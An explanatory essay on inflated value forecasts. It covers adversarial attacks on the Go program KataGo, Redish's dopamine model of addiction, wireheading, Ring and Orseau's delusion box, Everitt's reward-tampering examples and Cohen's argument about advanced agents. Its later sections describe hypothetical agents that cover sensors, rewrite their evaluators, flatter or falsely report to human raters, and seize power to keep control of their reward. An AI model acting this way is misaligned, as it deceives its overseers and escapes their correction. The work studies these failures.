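An agent that keeps testing its forecasts can correct the inflated ones if nothing interferes with the tests. But an opponent can steer the agent into situations that it judges too favourably, as researchers have shown in the board game Go. According to one theory, drugs cause addiction by distorting the error signal that the brain learns from.

### A Go program that expected to win

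In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by surrounding it. KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program, learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and forecasts the chance of winning from any position. KataGo also searches ahead before each move. Researchers measure this search in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines.

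If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, KataGo's forecast is a value function, and the result of the game is the received reward. The designers want KataGo to win, so there is no reward gap, and any inflation in the forecast is entirely a prediction gap.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program, the adversary, only to beat KataGo. The adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could run that network on any position but had no access to the numbers inside it.

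The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The researchers then gave KataGo a rule against such passes, and the adversary lost all 1,000 test games. When they repeated the training against this version, the new adversary used a different strategy. It induced KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones, then surrounded and captured it.

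This second adversary won all 1,048 games when KataGo played without search. The researchers estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits per move, but the adversary won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games at that setting. In 50 games at each setting, it won 82 per cent when KataGo used a million visits per move and 72 per cent at ten million, which takes over an hour per move on a fast home computer.

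The adversary plays Go so poorly that amateurs beat it. But one of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from its games and won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. The expert also won after giving the bot a head start of nine stones. For comparison, 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo by two games to one in July 2026, playing conventional Go with a head start of two stones.

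Wang and colleagues also recorded KataGo's forecasts during the games it lost. For most of a typical game, KataGo forecast a win with more than 99 per cent confidence. The forecast then collapsed, often one move before the adversary captured the ring. In some games it swung back and forth before settling on a loss. The adversary's forecasts were less confident and changed more slowly. At 4,096 visits KataGo won about 3 per cent of its games against the adversary, so a forecast of 99 per cent was too high by about 96 percentage points on average.

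KataGo chooses moves that lead to positions with high forecasts, so overrating the ring also makes it more likely to build one. More search helps because it makes KataGo more likely to find the capture before it happens.

### Attempts to correct the forecast

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08 per cent of its practice games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, a new version of KataGo, using only 32 visits, had won all 50 of its games against the original adversary. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against this version, and the retrained adversary won 47 per cent of games at 4,096 visits.

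In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences by training new adversaries against each. The first was used in KataGo's later versions, which were trained on many more ring positions. The second was nine rounds of training in which KataGo learned to beat the latest adversary and the adversary then learned to beat the improved KataGo. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small patches, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

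| Defence | Visits per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions, to May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| Practice on ring positions, to December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice on ring positions, to May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

These rates give only a rough ranking of the defences, because the adversaries had different amounts of training. Most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring. Human players find these variations similar and equally easy to stop, but training KataGo against one didn't reliably help it against the next. Tseng and colleagues also found a new kind of attack, in which KataGo gave away two stones for no reason and a rule against repeating positions then stopped it from recapturing. This attack won 91 per cent of games against the December 2023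 version at 512 visits.

The defences did make attacks harder. After the nine rounds, one new adversary won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits but 4 per cent at 4,096. Defending against any fixed attack also took little computing power. Over the nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them.

The vision transformer had the same weakness, and it lost 2.5 per cent of games at 512 visits to the original adversary, even though that adversary had never trained against it. This counts against the suggestion by KataGo's developer that a convolutional network might learn a local method for judging whether a group is safe, and that this method fails on large rings. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause. A program that plays only against itself may never meet an opponent that builds such positions, and so may never correct its forecasts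 for them.

Later work has reduced the errors. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024), Ju, Wu and colleagues combined convolutional and transformer layers in one network and tested it on 24 recorded games with the ring attack. The attack's estimated success fell from 70 to 24 per cent. Because the games were already recorded, the test doesn't show how the network would do against an adversary trained to beat it.

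*Search-contempt* (2025) changes how a chess program practises so that it seeks out positions its network misjudges. In one example, the network rated a lost position as even, at 0.004, when its true value was about −0.82. Practising from such positions gives the program a chance to correct those misjudgements. But the program still uses its own search to find the positions, so it may miss errors that only a different opponent would expose.

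Large errors also occur when nobody tries to cause them. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) describes a textbook problem in which Black can save a group by first letting White capture some of its stones. On a scale from −1 to 1, a network rated one position in the problem at 0.99 for White. The paper suggests that such sacrifices may be too rare in the training data for the network to judge them well.

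High average accuracy doesn't protect a forecaster from an opponent who can choose what it has to judge. Suppose a game-playing program's forecast is too high by 0.99 in one position out of 100,000 and exactly right in all the others. If the program meets all these positions equally often, its average error is about 0.00001. An opponent who can bring about the bad position in every game makes the program err by 0.99 each time, although its forecasts haven't changed.

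Each loss gave KataGo clear evidence that its forecast had been too high, and further training on similar games lowered the forecast. But if something distorts the error signal, more experience can make the forecast worse.

### Dopamine as a teaching signal

Bursts of activity in dopamine neurons track the reward prediction error. Wolfram Schultz and colleagues found that as an animal learns that a cue predicts a reward, the burst moves from the reward to the cue. Temporal-difference learning explains this shift. The unexpected cue raises the forecast, which produces a positive error. The reward then arrives as forecast, so it produces no error. In 1996, Read Montague and colleagues proposed that the dopamine signal was the error used in temporal-difference learning.

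This error signal is different from pleasure. Redish (2021), in *Addiction from a Computational Perspective*, gives the example of a soda machine. If you get the one soda you paid for, you have nothing to learn, but you still enjoy the drink.

Cocaine raises dopamine directly, by blocking its removal from the gaps between neurons. Nicotine and heroin raise it indirectly. Redish (2004), in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*, asked what would happen if the brain treated this extra dopamine as a prediction error. The user would then learn that the drug was better than expected, however high their expectation already was.

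### A surge that learning cannot cancel

In Redish's model, the agent goes from state s to state s′ after a delay d and receives a reward R there. The error δ (delta) for an ordinary reward is

δ = γᵈ[R + V(s′)] − V(s)

where γ is the discount factor. A drug adds a dopamine surge of size D, and the error becomes

δ = max{γᵈ[R + V(s′)] − V(s) + D, D}

Here "max" means the larger of the two quantities in the braces, so the error is never less than D. In both cases the agent then updates its forecast using V(s) ← V(s) + ηδ, where η is the step size.

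Suppose the reward comes without delay and nothing follows it. The ordinary error is then R − V(s), and the drug's error is the larger of R − V(s) + D and D. The table starts both forecasts at 0, with R at 1, D at 0.1 and η at one half:

| Experience | Error, ordinary reward | Forecast afterwards | Error, drug | Forecast afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 1.100 | 0.550 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.750 | 0.550 | 0.825 |
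| 3 | 0.250 | 0.875 | 0.275 | 0.963 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.938 | 0.138 | 1.031 |
| 5 | 0.063 | 0.969 | 0.100 | 1.081 |
| 6 | 0.031 | 0.984 | 0.100 | 1.131 |
| 20 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.100 | 1.831 |
| 100 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.100 | 5.831 |

The forecast for the ordinary reward approaches 1, and its error shrinks to zero. The forecast for the drug behaves similarly for the first few doses, but from the fifth dose on, each dose adds 0.05 to it. After 100 doses the forecast is 5.83, although the reward is still 1. A correct error signal at the next dose would be −4.83, which would bring the forecast down quickly. The drug produces an error of +0.1 instead, so the forecast rises again.

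The forecast keeps growing only because the error has a lower limit. If the drug simply added 0.1 to the ordinary error, the forecast would stop at 1.1, because the reward would then fall 0.1 short of the forecast and cancel the drug's effect. A cleaning robot whose error signal never fell below 0.1 when it reached its charging dock would eventually value the dock more than any clean floor.

An agent in this model chooses between options with probabilities proportional to their forecasts, so it doesn't always choose the drug. If the alternative is worth 2, the agent picks the drug 34 per cent of the time after four doses and 74 per cent after 100. Redish suggests this may explain why treatment programmes that reward people with vouchers for not taking drugs have some success. His model predicts that vouchers work best early, before the drug's forecast has grown much. In his simulations, higher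 costs reduced drug-taking less than they reduced the pursuit of ordinary rewards.

Redish thought it highly unlikely that the forecast really grows without limit, because the body adapts to the drug. He also simulated a version in which each dose reduced the effect of dopamine by 1 per cent. The forecasts stayed finite and the agent behaved in much the same way. With this change, the surges in the example above would add less than 5 to the forecast in total, however many doses the agent took.

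### Testing the model

The model predicts that a trained animal will have two dopamine surges, one at the cue and one when the drug arrives. Redish cited an experiment by Phillips and colleagues that found both in rats trained to associate a light and sound with cocaine. Later work by Aragona and colleagues also found both, but in different parts of the nucleus accumbens, a brain region involved in motivation. The review *Disordered gambling* describes the evidence in humans as less clear.

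A harder test uses an effect called blocking. Suppose an animal learns that a light predicts food. The experimenter then presents the light together with a tone, again followed by food. The light already predicts the food, so there is no prediction error and the animal learns little about the tone. If a drug replaces the food, Redish's model produces an error of at least D every time, so the animal should also learn about the tone and blocking should fail.

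Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler (2007), in *Blocking of conditioning to a cocaine-paired stimulus*, tested this prediction with cocaine. Blocking occurred, which contradicted the model.

Marks and colleagues tested a different prediction of Redish's model in 2010. They trained rats to press two levers for equal doses of cocaine, then removed one lever and reduced the dose from the other. According to the model, the remaining lever should become more valuable with each dose, even a small one. If the rats were learning what to expect from the lever, its value should fall. The results didn't fit the model.

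The model may still describe some animals. In 2014, Jaffe and colleagues tested blocking with food and nicotine in the same rats. All the rats showed blocking with food, and most showed it with nicotine. But, as the model predicts, the rats that responded most strongly to nicotine did not show blocking with it. Redish connects this with evidence that only a minority of people and animals that take a drug become addicted. On that view, the earlier experiments may have averaged over many animals to which the model doesn't apply.

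Blocking is now in dispute. In *Strawman argument characterises critique of Kamin blocking effect*, Seraganian (2022) responds to researchers who had failed to reproduce it 15 times, arguing that their methods were at fault. If blocking is unreliable, its absence in a few rats is weaker support for the model, although those rats did show it with food. Unreliability is a weaker explanation for Panlilio and colleagues' result, because they found blocking where the model predicts none.

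Measuring how much an animal values a drug is also difficult. One common test keeps doubling the number of lever presses required for a dose until the rat stops. Rats will usually press more for cocaine than for saccharin, a sweetener. But when Serge Ahmed's laboratory let the same rats choose between the two, the rats reliably chose saccharin. *Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats* suggests that because cocaine is a stimulant, the doses a rat has already taken may make it press more, regardless of how much it values the next one. When the researchers added a ten-minute wait after each reward, the most presses the rats would make for a dose of cocaine fell to about the most they would make for sweetened water. Judging by lever pressing alone can therefore make a rat's forecast look more inflated than it is.

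### Later versions of the theory

Redish's 2004 model also has trouble explaining gambling addiction, because a slot machine delivers no drug. *Disordered gambling* notes that the model seems to give drugs a unique power to cause addiction. In 2007, Redish and colleagues proposed another way a forecast can become inflated. In their model, a win raises the agent's forecast for the current situation, but a loss can lead the agent to decide that it was in a different kind of situation. A gambler might blame a loss on the wrong table or an unlucky day and still expect to win in the "right" conditions. The forecast then rises more after wins than it falls after losses, even though the error signal is working normally.

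*A unified framework for addiction* (Redish, Jensen and Johnson, 2008) attributes addiction to many possible weaknesses in how people and animals make decisions. A drug might inflate a forecast through dopamine, but a teenager might also start smoking because they falsely believe it will impress people. Someone else might give too little weight to future harm. Redish's later chapter concludes that addiction is a symptom with several possible causes, so the best treatment depends on which ones affect a particular patient.

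Other models divide the forecast between several systems. *Drug-dominated dopamine circuits spiral addicts down to a cognitive/behavioral conflict* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2012) describes a hierarchy with abstract plans above simple habits. In this model, drugs gradually raise the value of drug-seeking at the habit level, while its value at the abstract level stays low. This could explain why people keep seeking a drug that they say isn't worth taking.

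### Wanting without liking

People can also want a drug more without enjoying it more. The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson distinguished the two in rats by watching the animals' faces, which react differently to pleasant and unpleasant tastes. Changing the rats' dopamine signals changed their motivation to seek rewards but not their facial reactions. Changing opioid signals did affect the facial reactions. Berridge and Robinson call the dopamine-driven motivation to seek a reward "wanting" and the pleasure of receiving it "liking".

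Redish compares wanting to the value function, because both guide an agent towards a future reward. In the worked example, the forecast for the drug rises from 1.03 after the fourth dose to 5.83 after the hundredth, while the reward from each dose stays at 1. If the forecast corresponds to wanting and the reward roughly to liking, the user wants the drug nearly six times as much but enjoys it no more than before. The match isn't exact, since the model has no separate variable for pleasure. Berridge and Robinson's distinction between wanting and liking also doesn't depend on Redish's equation being right.

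A strong want doesn't have to determine what a person does. Holton and Berridge (2014), in *Addiction Between Choice and Compulsion*, accept that people have little direct control over their dopamine system, but argue that they may still control how it affects their actions. They compare this to perception, where people can't choose what they see but can choose how to respond to it. According to Redish's later chapter, treatments that help patients imagine specific events in their own future have reduced drug use. Researchers don't yet know whether these treatments work by making patients care more about later rewards or by giving deliberate planning more influence over habit.

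## Wireheading as a correct forecast of a corrupted reward

An agent wireheads when it changes the process that produces its reward signal in order to raise the signal, without achieving what its designers meant the signal to reward. The cleaning robot does this if it covers its dirt sensor on purpose. When tape first stuck to the sensor by accident, the robot received the same 60 points, but it wasn't wireheading because it hadn't planned the result. Wireheading doesn't require a forecasting error, because the agent can receive exactly the reward it forecast. In Redish's model of addiction, by contrast, the forecast for a drug keeps rising although each dose brings the same reward.

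### From rats to artificial agents

The word "wireheading" goes back to experiments on rats in the 1950s. James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes in rats' brains and noticed that the animals kept returning to the place where they had received a current. In *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation* (1954), they reported that the current worked as a reward. In Olds's apparatus, a rat that got no current pressed a pedal about 25 times in the first hour, because it stepped on the pedal whenever it looked out of the only opening, and about five times an hour or less after that. If pressing delivered a current, the rat pressed at least 200 times an hour.

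In later experiments, rats pressed thousands of times an hour, and some gave up food to the point of starvation when both food and stimulation were available for only a limited time each day. The effect depended on where the electrode was. In a 48-hour test, rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus pressed until they were exhausted, while rats with electrodes further forward slowed down after four to eight hours. A 1986 medical report describes a patient who could stimulate her own brain at home. She spent whole days doing so, neglected her family and developed a sore on the finger she used to adjust the current.

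The science fiction writer Larry Niven coined the term in his 1969 novella *Death by Ecstasy*. His "wireheads" have an implant that sends a current to the brain's pleasure centre. AI researchers borrowed the word for systems that take over their own reward signal. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) traces the word to the rat experiments.

The rats fit the AI definition only loosely. They correctly expected a current from the pedal, but the researchers, not the rats, had wired the pedal to the brain. Stimulation also releases dopamine, so it may have distorted the rats' error signal in the way Redish proposed for drugs, which could have inflated their forecasts as well.

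### AIXI

AIXI, a theoretical agent defined by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, is a pure example of an agent that maximises predicted reward. It treats its environment as an unknown computer program. It considers every program that could have produced its observations so far, given its own actions, and weights each by 2⁻ˡ, where l is the program's length in bits, so shorter programs count for more. For each possible action, AIXI uses these weights to average the future rewards that the programs predict, assuming that it will also act as well as possible at every later step. It then takes the action with the highest average. No computer could carry out this calculation, but AIXI gives theorists a precisely defined agent to reason about.

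AIXI receives its reward from the environment along with its other observations. *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* describes the same arrangement, in which the agent tries to get as much reward as it can and must learn for itself what brings reward. Nothing in AIXI's calculation represents what the designers wanted. AIXI also combines its evidence with a prior, as Smith and Winkler recommend. If that prior is right, choosing the highest forecast adds no upward error on average, so the optimizer's curse can't explain any wireheading by AIXI.

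### The delusion box

Hutter's definition places AIXI outside its environment, where it can't touch the machinery that delivers its reward. A real robot can reach its own sensors. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, represent this possibility with an imaginary device they call the delusion box. Their argument has these premises:

1. Everything the ordinary world sends to the agent passes through the box first, including the reward, which is always between 0 and 1.
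2. At each step, the agent chooses an ordinary action and also a program for the box to run. The program can change anything that passes through. At the start it changes nothing.
3. The ordinary world can't read the program.
4. Nobody tells the agent about the box, but the agent has explored enough to consider it as likely as the argument requires.
5. Nothing can damage the agent or switch it off.

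An agent that maximises reward can have the box replace every reward with 1. Let P be the agent's probability that the box exists and works, and let r be the average reward it expects from honest behaviour if the box does exist. The average reward per step is then

using the box: at least P × 1 = P

not using it: at most P × r + (1 − P) × 1 = 1 − P(1 − r)

The first line assumes that an attempt to use a box that isn't there brings nothing. The second assumes that in a world with no box, honest behaviour brings the highest possible reward. Both assumptions favour honesty. Even so, using the box is better once P > 1 − P(1 − r). Moving the terms with P to one side gives P(2 − r) > 1, or

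P > 1/(2 − r)

If r is 0.5, the threshold is 1/1.5, or two thirds. At P = 0.7, for example, using the box is worth at least 0.7 and honesty is worth at most 0.65. An agent that can earn less by doing its job needs less confidence that tampering will work before it switches. The threshold is one half for an agent that earns nothing from honest work and about 0.91 for an agent that earns 0.9.

These thresholds are upper limits. If honest behaviour brings 0.5 whether or not the box exists, the agent switches once P is above 0.5. If the agent still collects its 0.5 after a failed attempt, any P above 0 is enough. Hibbard points out that Ring and Orseau's arguments look formal but are not complete proofs, and Ring and Orseau themselves call them "arguments".

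The same problem can arise without rewards. Ring and Orseau also consider an agent that tries to reach a goal as soon as possible but recognises the goal only by what it observes. Each step of delay halves the value of success. If the box can show the right observations after one step and actually reaching the goal takes five, the agent uses the box once P is above 2⁻⁴, or 1/16. An agent that tries to predict its observations correctly will also use the box, for instance to show itself the same picture forever.

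The exception is an agent that wants to learn as much as possible about its environment. It looks for observations it can't predict and learns little from a picture it programmed itself, so Ring and Orseau conclude that it won't use the box consistently. Hibbard objects that this agent's goal is too specialised to help designers who want a machine to do something else.

The reward-maximising agent only has to replace its reward, so it can still see the rest of the world. The goal-seeking and predicting agents also have to replace their other observations, so they can no longer see the world. Ring and Orseau think this makes them more like human drug users.

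They then drop the fifth premise and let the environment rewrite the agent's code. In a simplified case, the only possible replacement is a program that sets the reward to 0. An agent that already receives 1 at every step can't increase its reward, but it would lose that reward if its code were replaced. Its best behaviour is therefore the same as that of an agent whose only goal is to keep its code intact.

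Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019), in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, ran a computable approximation of AIXI in simulated grids from 7 by 7 to 20 by 20 squares. The agent could look for a dispenser that sometimes paid a high reward, or step on a blue square that replaced every later reward with about 10¹⁶. Agents that planned far enough ahead consistently chose the blue square, while weaker ones sometimes missed it. The agents knew the layout from the start, except for the dispenser's location. The runs therefore show that an agent will use a known way to corrupt its reward, but they are weak evidence that it would discover one.

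### Where an agent can interfere

The delusion box changes what reaches the agent, but an agent can interfere with other parts of the reward process too. Everitt and colleagues separate tampering with the reward function, which is usually a program on a nearby computer, from tampering with its inputs. The first type includes interfering with the human feedback that trains or updates the function. Their examples have close equivalents for the cleaning robot:

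| What the agent changes | Example | Equivalent for the cleaning robot |
|---|---|---|
| The reward program or its output | An agent uses a bug in Super Mario to run its own code and set the score | The robot edits the program to return 60 points every time |
| The human feedback | An agent writes its own update and installs it as if the manufacturer had sent it | The robot sends itself the residents' message that the floor is clean |
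| The program's inputs | A self-driving car uses a GPS bug to appear to have arrived | The robot covers its dirt sensor |

The Super Mario bug is real, although no agent has used it this way in their example. The other two are hypothetical.

They illustrate the first type with a grid in which an agent should push diamonds, not rocks, into a goal area. The reward at each step is

θ_d × (diamonds in the goal area) + θ_r × (rocks in the goal area)

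The designers want the reward per diamond, θ_d, to be 1 and the reward per rock, θ_r, to be −1. The program starts with the wrong settings and rewards rocks instead of diamonds, but a user corrects the settings if the agent passes by. The agent can also flip either setting by standing on a particular square. An agent that maximises received reward sets both to 1 and collects everything. With one diamond and two rocks in the goal area, it receives 3 points a step. By the designers' formula it should get 1 − 2 = −1, so the reward gap is 4.

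In a second grid, the settings are fixed but the agent can stick pictures of diamonds to its camera lens. It fills its view with them and walks to the goal area, where the reward program counts the pictures. If the agent uses the same camera to find its way, the pictures make that harder. If the reward program has its own camera, the agent can cover that one and still see, so it has more reason to tamper.

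An agent can also get undeserved reward without tampering. In a well-known case that Majha and colleagues mention, a program playing a boat-racing game circled one spot to collect points and never finished the race. The game counted the points correctly and the program didn't interfere with the count. The fault was in the designers' choice of score. Everitt and colleagues add that to identify tampering, one has to know not only the agent's movements and rewards but also which part of the environment is the reward process and what the designers assumed about it.

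Authors use "wireheading" for different kinds of tampering. Everitt and colleagues mention it as a name for tampering with the reward program or its output. Hibbard applies it to the delusion box, which changes the inputs. Majha and colleagues include both, along with tampering with the agent's own beliefs. For example, a robot that receives reward for believing that a room is tidy might edit that belief in its memory. Majha and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may also cover an agent that repairs its designers' mistakes. Such a repair isn't wireheading in the sense used for the cleaning robot, because it brings the reward closer to the intended value.

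### What the reward stands for

Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has already discovered the delusion box. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue that an advanced agent would find such an opportunity while working out what earns it reward. In a Hear This Idea podcast interview, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains the argument with a thought experiment that removes every other difficulty. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that correctly reports how good the world is. A camera films the number, and a computer passes it to the agent as its reward.

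The agent can explain its past rewards in two ways. Under what Cohen calls the distal model, the reward equals the number on the box. Under what he calls the proximal model, it equals the number the camera records. As long as nothing has come between the box and the camera, both models fit every past reward equally well, so the agent can't learn which is correct from more of the same experience.

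But the agent can test the two models. Suppose it holds a sheet of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera while the box displays 0.4. The distal model predicts a reward of 0.4 and the proximal model predicts 1. The agent receives 1, so it rejects the distal model. The best plan is now to control what the camera sees and to stop anyone from interfering.

An agent could also consider the hypothesis, which its designers might favor, that the number on the box was the goal and the paper only corrupted the message. Like the proximal model, this hypothesis predicts a reward of 1 when the paper is in place. The two differ only in what the reward is supposed to mean, and the agent can't tell from the reward which is right. Cohen and colleagues write that the agent may conclude that the sending of the reward satisfied its designers, and that "no observation can refute that".

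The full argument has six assumptions. The agent must be at least as good as a person at thinking of hypotheses about where its reward comes from. It must plan rationally under uncertainty, which includes seeking information when the benefits outweigh the downsides. It must not start out overwhelmingly confident in the distal model, and experiments must have only small downsides. Together, these four assumptions imply that the agent will run the test and then prefer the proximal model. The last two assumptions are that an agent with enough possible actions can probably gain lasting control of its reward, and that an advanced agent will beat less capable opponents who try to stop it.

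A small calculation shows how the assumptions about confidence, cost and planning work together. Suppose honest work earns 0.5 a step, and the agent gives the proximal model a probability p. The test takes one step. If the proximal model is true, the agent gains 0.5 on that step and on every later one, because it can keep the paper in place. If the model is false, the agent loses 0.5 once. With N steps to go, including the test, the experiment is worthwhile if

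0.5 × p × N > 0.5 × (1 − p), or N > (1 − p)/p

The agent needs only ten steps if p is 0.1, but about a billion if p is one in a billion. An agent that cares only about its next five rewards won't run the test in either case. This calculation assumes nobody takes the paper away, which is why Cohen thinks a far-sighted agent would also try to gain power over the people who could.

Cohen says that some agents don't meet the argument's assumptions. For a chess program, "I get reward for winning" is a far simpler explanation than one that involves the Earth, a computer and the people who run it. The program also has no obvious way to test the second explanation by moving pieces. Short-sighted agents may not find experiments worthwhile, and Cohen has designed a cautious agent that doesn't plan as the argument requires.

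The designers could also try to rule out the proximal model with examples, by holding up false numbers to the camera and pressing a button to mark those rewards as mistakes. But the agent could then hypothesize that reward equals whatever the camera sees while nobody is pressing the button. The examples make the proximal model slightly more complicated without refuting it. Cohen thinks it would be worth investigating whether many such complications could make an agent ignore the model.

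Critics object that an agent can model reward without pursuing it. A monk may predict that a drug would feel more rewarding than meditation and still refuse to take it. A video game player can want a high score but not one obtained by cheating. Cohen replies that an agent that has to master a series of unfamiliar games must treat some observation, such as the score, as evidence about its goal, and that it can interfere with that observation. His reply is strongest for agents like AIXI, which maximise received reward by definition. Whether training produces such agents is a separate question.

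Cohen also doubts that an agent would start with minor tampering, because people would switch it off if it did something visibly wrong, and it would lose all its later reward. This argument assumes that the agent can foresee their reaction. The cleaning robot can't, so it would try the tape.

### What experience does to each error

An overestimated plan and a successful act of tampering can have the same forecast beforehand, but the agent learns opposite things from carrying them out. Suppose vacuuming room by room now cleans only 50 of the flat's 60 square metres, and the robot forecasts this correctly. It forecasts 60 for the fast route, which really earns 25. It forecasts only 40 for covering the sensor, which earns 60 and leaves the whole floor dirty. With a step size of one half, repeated tries have these effects:

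| Tries of each plan | Fast route: forecast | Fast route: prediction gap | Covered sensor: forecast | Covered sensor: prediction gap | Covered sensor: reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 35 | 40 | −20 | 60 |
| 1 | 42.5 | 17.5 | 50 | −10 | 60 |
| 2 | 33.8 | 8.8 | 55 | −5 | 60 |
| 3 | 29.4 | 4.4 | 57.5 | −2.5 | 60 |
| 6 | 25.5 | 0.5 | 59.7 | −0.3 | 60 |

The robot starts out preferring the fast route. After one run brings less reward than forecast, it goes back to vacuuming. If it then covers the sensor twice while exploring, its forecast for doing so rises to 55, above the 50 for vacuuming. From then on, the robot covers the sensor whenever it isn't exploring. Its average reward gap rises from 0 to 60 a run, while its average prediction gap stays close to zero.

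Over six tries, the sum of the two gaps falls from 35 to 0.5 for the fast route but rises from 40 to 59.7 for the covered sensor. With the sensor covered, the robot's forecast of its own reward becomes more accurate with every try but worse by the designers' standard.

For the same reason, most ways of preventing overestimates don't prevent wireheading. Double Q-learning would give covering the sensor a value of about 60, because that is what the robot receives. Several models trained on the robot's experience would all correctly predict 60. A more accurate world model would make it easier for the robot to find tampering that works. Pessimism helps as long as the robot has no record of tampering, because it makes the robot avoid untested options such as covering the sensor. Once the record contains enough successful attempts, the penalty for uncertainty becomes too small to prevent tampering.

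Tampering can also distort what the agent has learned about other actions. If the tape stays on the sensor, the robot receives 60 points whatever it does, so when it takes the fast route, its forecast for that route climbs from about 25 back towards 60. If a resident later peels off the tape, the forecast is about 35 points too high, and the old reward gap has become a prediction gap. The robot can correct the prediction gap by trying the route again.

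Somebody could inspect the floor after each run and deduct the undeserved points. The robot would then forecast less reward for covering the sensor and might go back to vacuuming. But the inspection would now help determine the reward, so the robot could learn to interfere with that too. Everitt and colleagues examine a different remedy, in which the agent judges future plans by its current reward function.

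### Cases near the boundary

Covering the camera is hard to classify as tampering or normal use. If the robot puts a picture of a clean floor in front of its camera, the camera still works and correctly shows the picture. Everitt and colleagues count this as tampering because the picture breaks the connection between the image and the floor, which is what the designers care about. But some changes in that connection are normal, because the robot has to turn its camera to get around, and the view changes each time.

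Suppose the robot instead spends every inspection lap facing the one clean corner of the flat. It hasn't altered the camera, and the designers expected it to turn, so this looks more like the boat that circled for points. But someone could equally argue that the designers never meant the robot to choose what to inspect. With either trick, the robot receives the 60 points it forecast for a dirty floor, so the prediction gap is zero and the reward gap is large. The robot will learn to repeat either one, regardless of how people classify it.

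The same problem arises when a person gives the reward. Suppose a resident rates the robot's cleaning out of 10, and the work deserves a 5. The robot compliments the resident, forecasts a 9 and gets it. The prediction gap is 0 and the reward gap is 4, so the robot learns to flatter. If the compliment instead annoys the resident, who gives a 4, the prediction gap is 5 and the robot learns to stop flattering.

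Whether successful flattery is also tampering depends on what it does to the resident. If the resident has always been generous to polite machines, the robot is exploiting an existing flaw in their judgment, which isn't tampering. It would be tampering if the robot corrupted the resident's information by falsely reporting that it cleaned behind the sofa, or changed how the resident judges by wearing down their standards over several months. Everitt and colleagues mention a hypothesis that social media algorithms influence their users' emotions to get more "likes". If that is true, and the algorithms' task is to provide useful content, Everitt and colleagues count it as tampering that already happens.

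Suppose engineers instead train the robot with a learned reward model that gives the compliment a 9, although the real resident would give it a 4. The robot then correctly forecasts that it will receive a 9. Because the resident's annoyance doesn't affect the reward, the robot learns to flatter someone who dislikes flattery.

An agent can also be wrong about whether tampering will work. Suppose the designers have added a second dirt sensor that the robot doesn't know about. The robot covers the first one, expecting 60 points, and receives 0 because the floor is dirty. It tried to wirehead, but the result is an ordinary overestimate, with a prediction gap of 60 and a reward gap of 0. If the second sensor checks only half the floor, the robot receives 30, and both gaps are 30.

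The optimizer's curse also applies to plans for tampering. A robot that considers a hundred ways to fool its sensors and picks the one with the highest forecast will probably pick one it has overrated. Early attempts may therefore fail more often than the robot expects, and each failure lowers its forecast for the plan it tried. But a robot that fails after covering one sensor learns only that covering that sensor alone doesn't work. If it then finds the second sensor and covers both, it receives the full 60 points.

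## Agents that can change their own evaluator

A robot that tapes over its sensor changes the input to its reward program. A more capable robot might instead rewrite its evaluator, the part of itself that scores its plans. Whether it has a reason to do so depends on whether it scores that plan with its current evaluator or by predicting the score the rewritten evaluator will give.

Suppose the cleaning robot's evaluator gives one point per square metre cleaned, and the robot is planning its next ten runs. It can vacuum 50 square metres a run, or it can replace the evaluator with a program that returns 60 after every run whatever the outcome, leaving it no reason to clean. If the robot picks the plan with the highest predicted future scores, it replaces the evaluator, because that plan is worth 600 points and vacuuming is worth 500. If it scores the predicted outcomes with its current evaluator,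 replacing the evaluator is worth 0, so it vacuums. The two rules give the same score to any plan that leaves the evaluator unchanged, so a test can distinguish them only if the robot has a chance to change its evaluator.

### Three ways to judge a rewrite

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) compares three kinds of agent that can rewrite themselves. The evaluator in its model is a utility function, which gives every history of actions and observations a score between 0 and 1. With each action, the agent also picks the utility function or policy it will use from the next step on. The model deliberately exaggerates this ability by letting the agent make any rewrite at any time and know what the rewrite will do. Ordinary learning doesn't count as self-modification here, because an agent such as a Q-learner follows the same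 learning program throughout, even as its behaviour changes with experience.

Let u₁ be the agent's present utility function, and u₂, u₃ and so on the ones it will have after this step and later ones. Let h₁ be the history up to the end of this step, h₂ the history up to the end of the next, and so on. The policies π₁, π₂, π₃ follow the same numbering as the utility functions, and E stands for the expected value. When the agents choose their present action, they maximise these quantities:

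- **Hedonistic agent:** E[u₂(h₁) + γu₃(h₂) + γ²u₄(h₃) + …]
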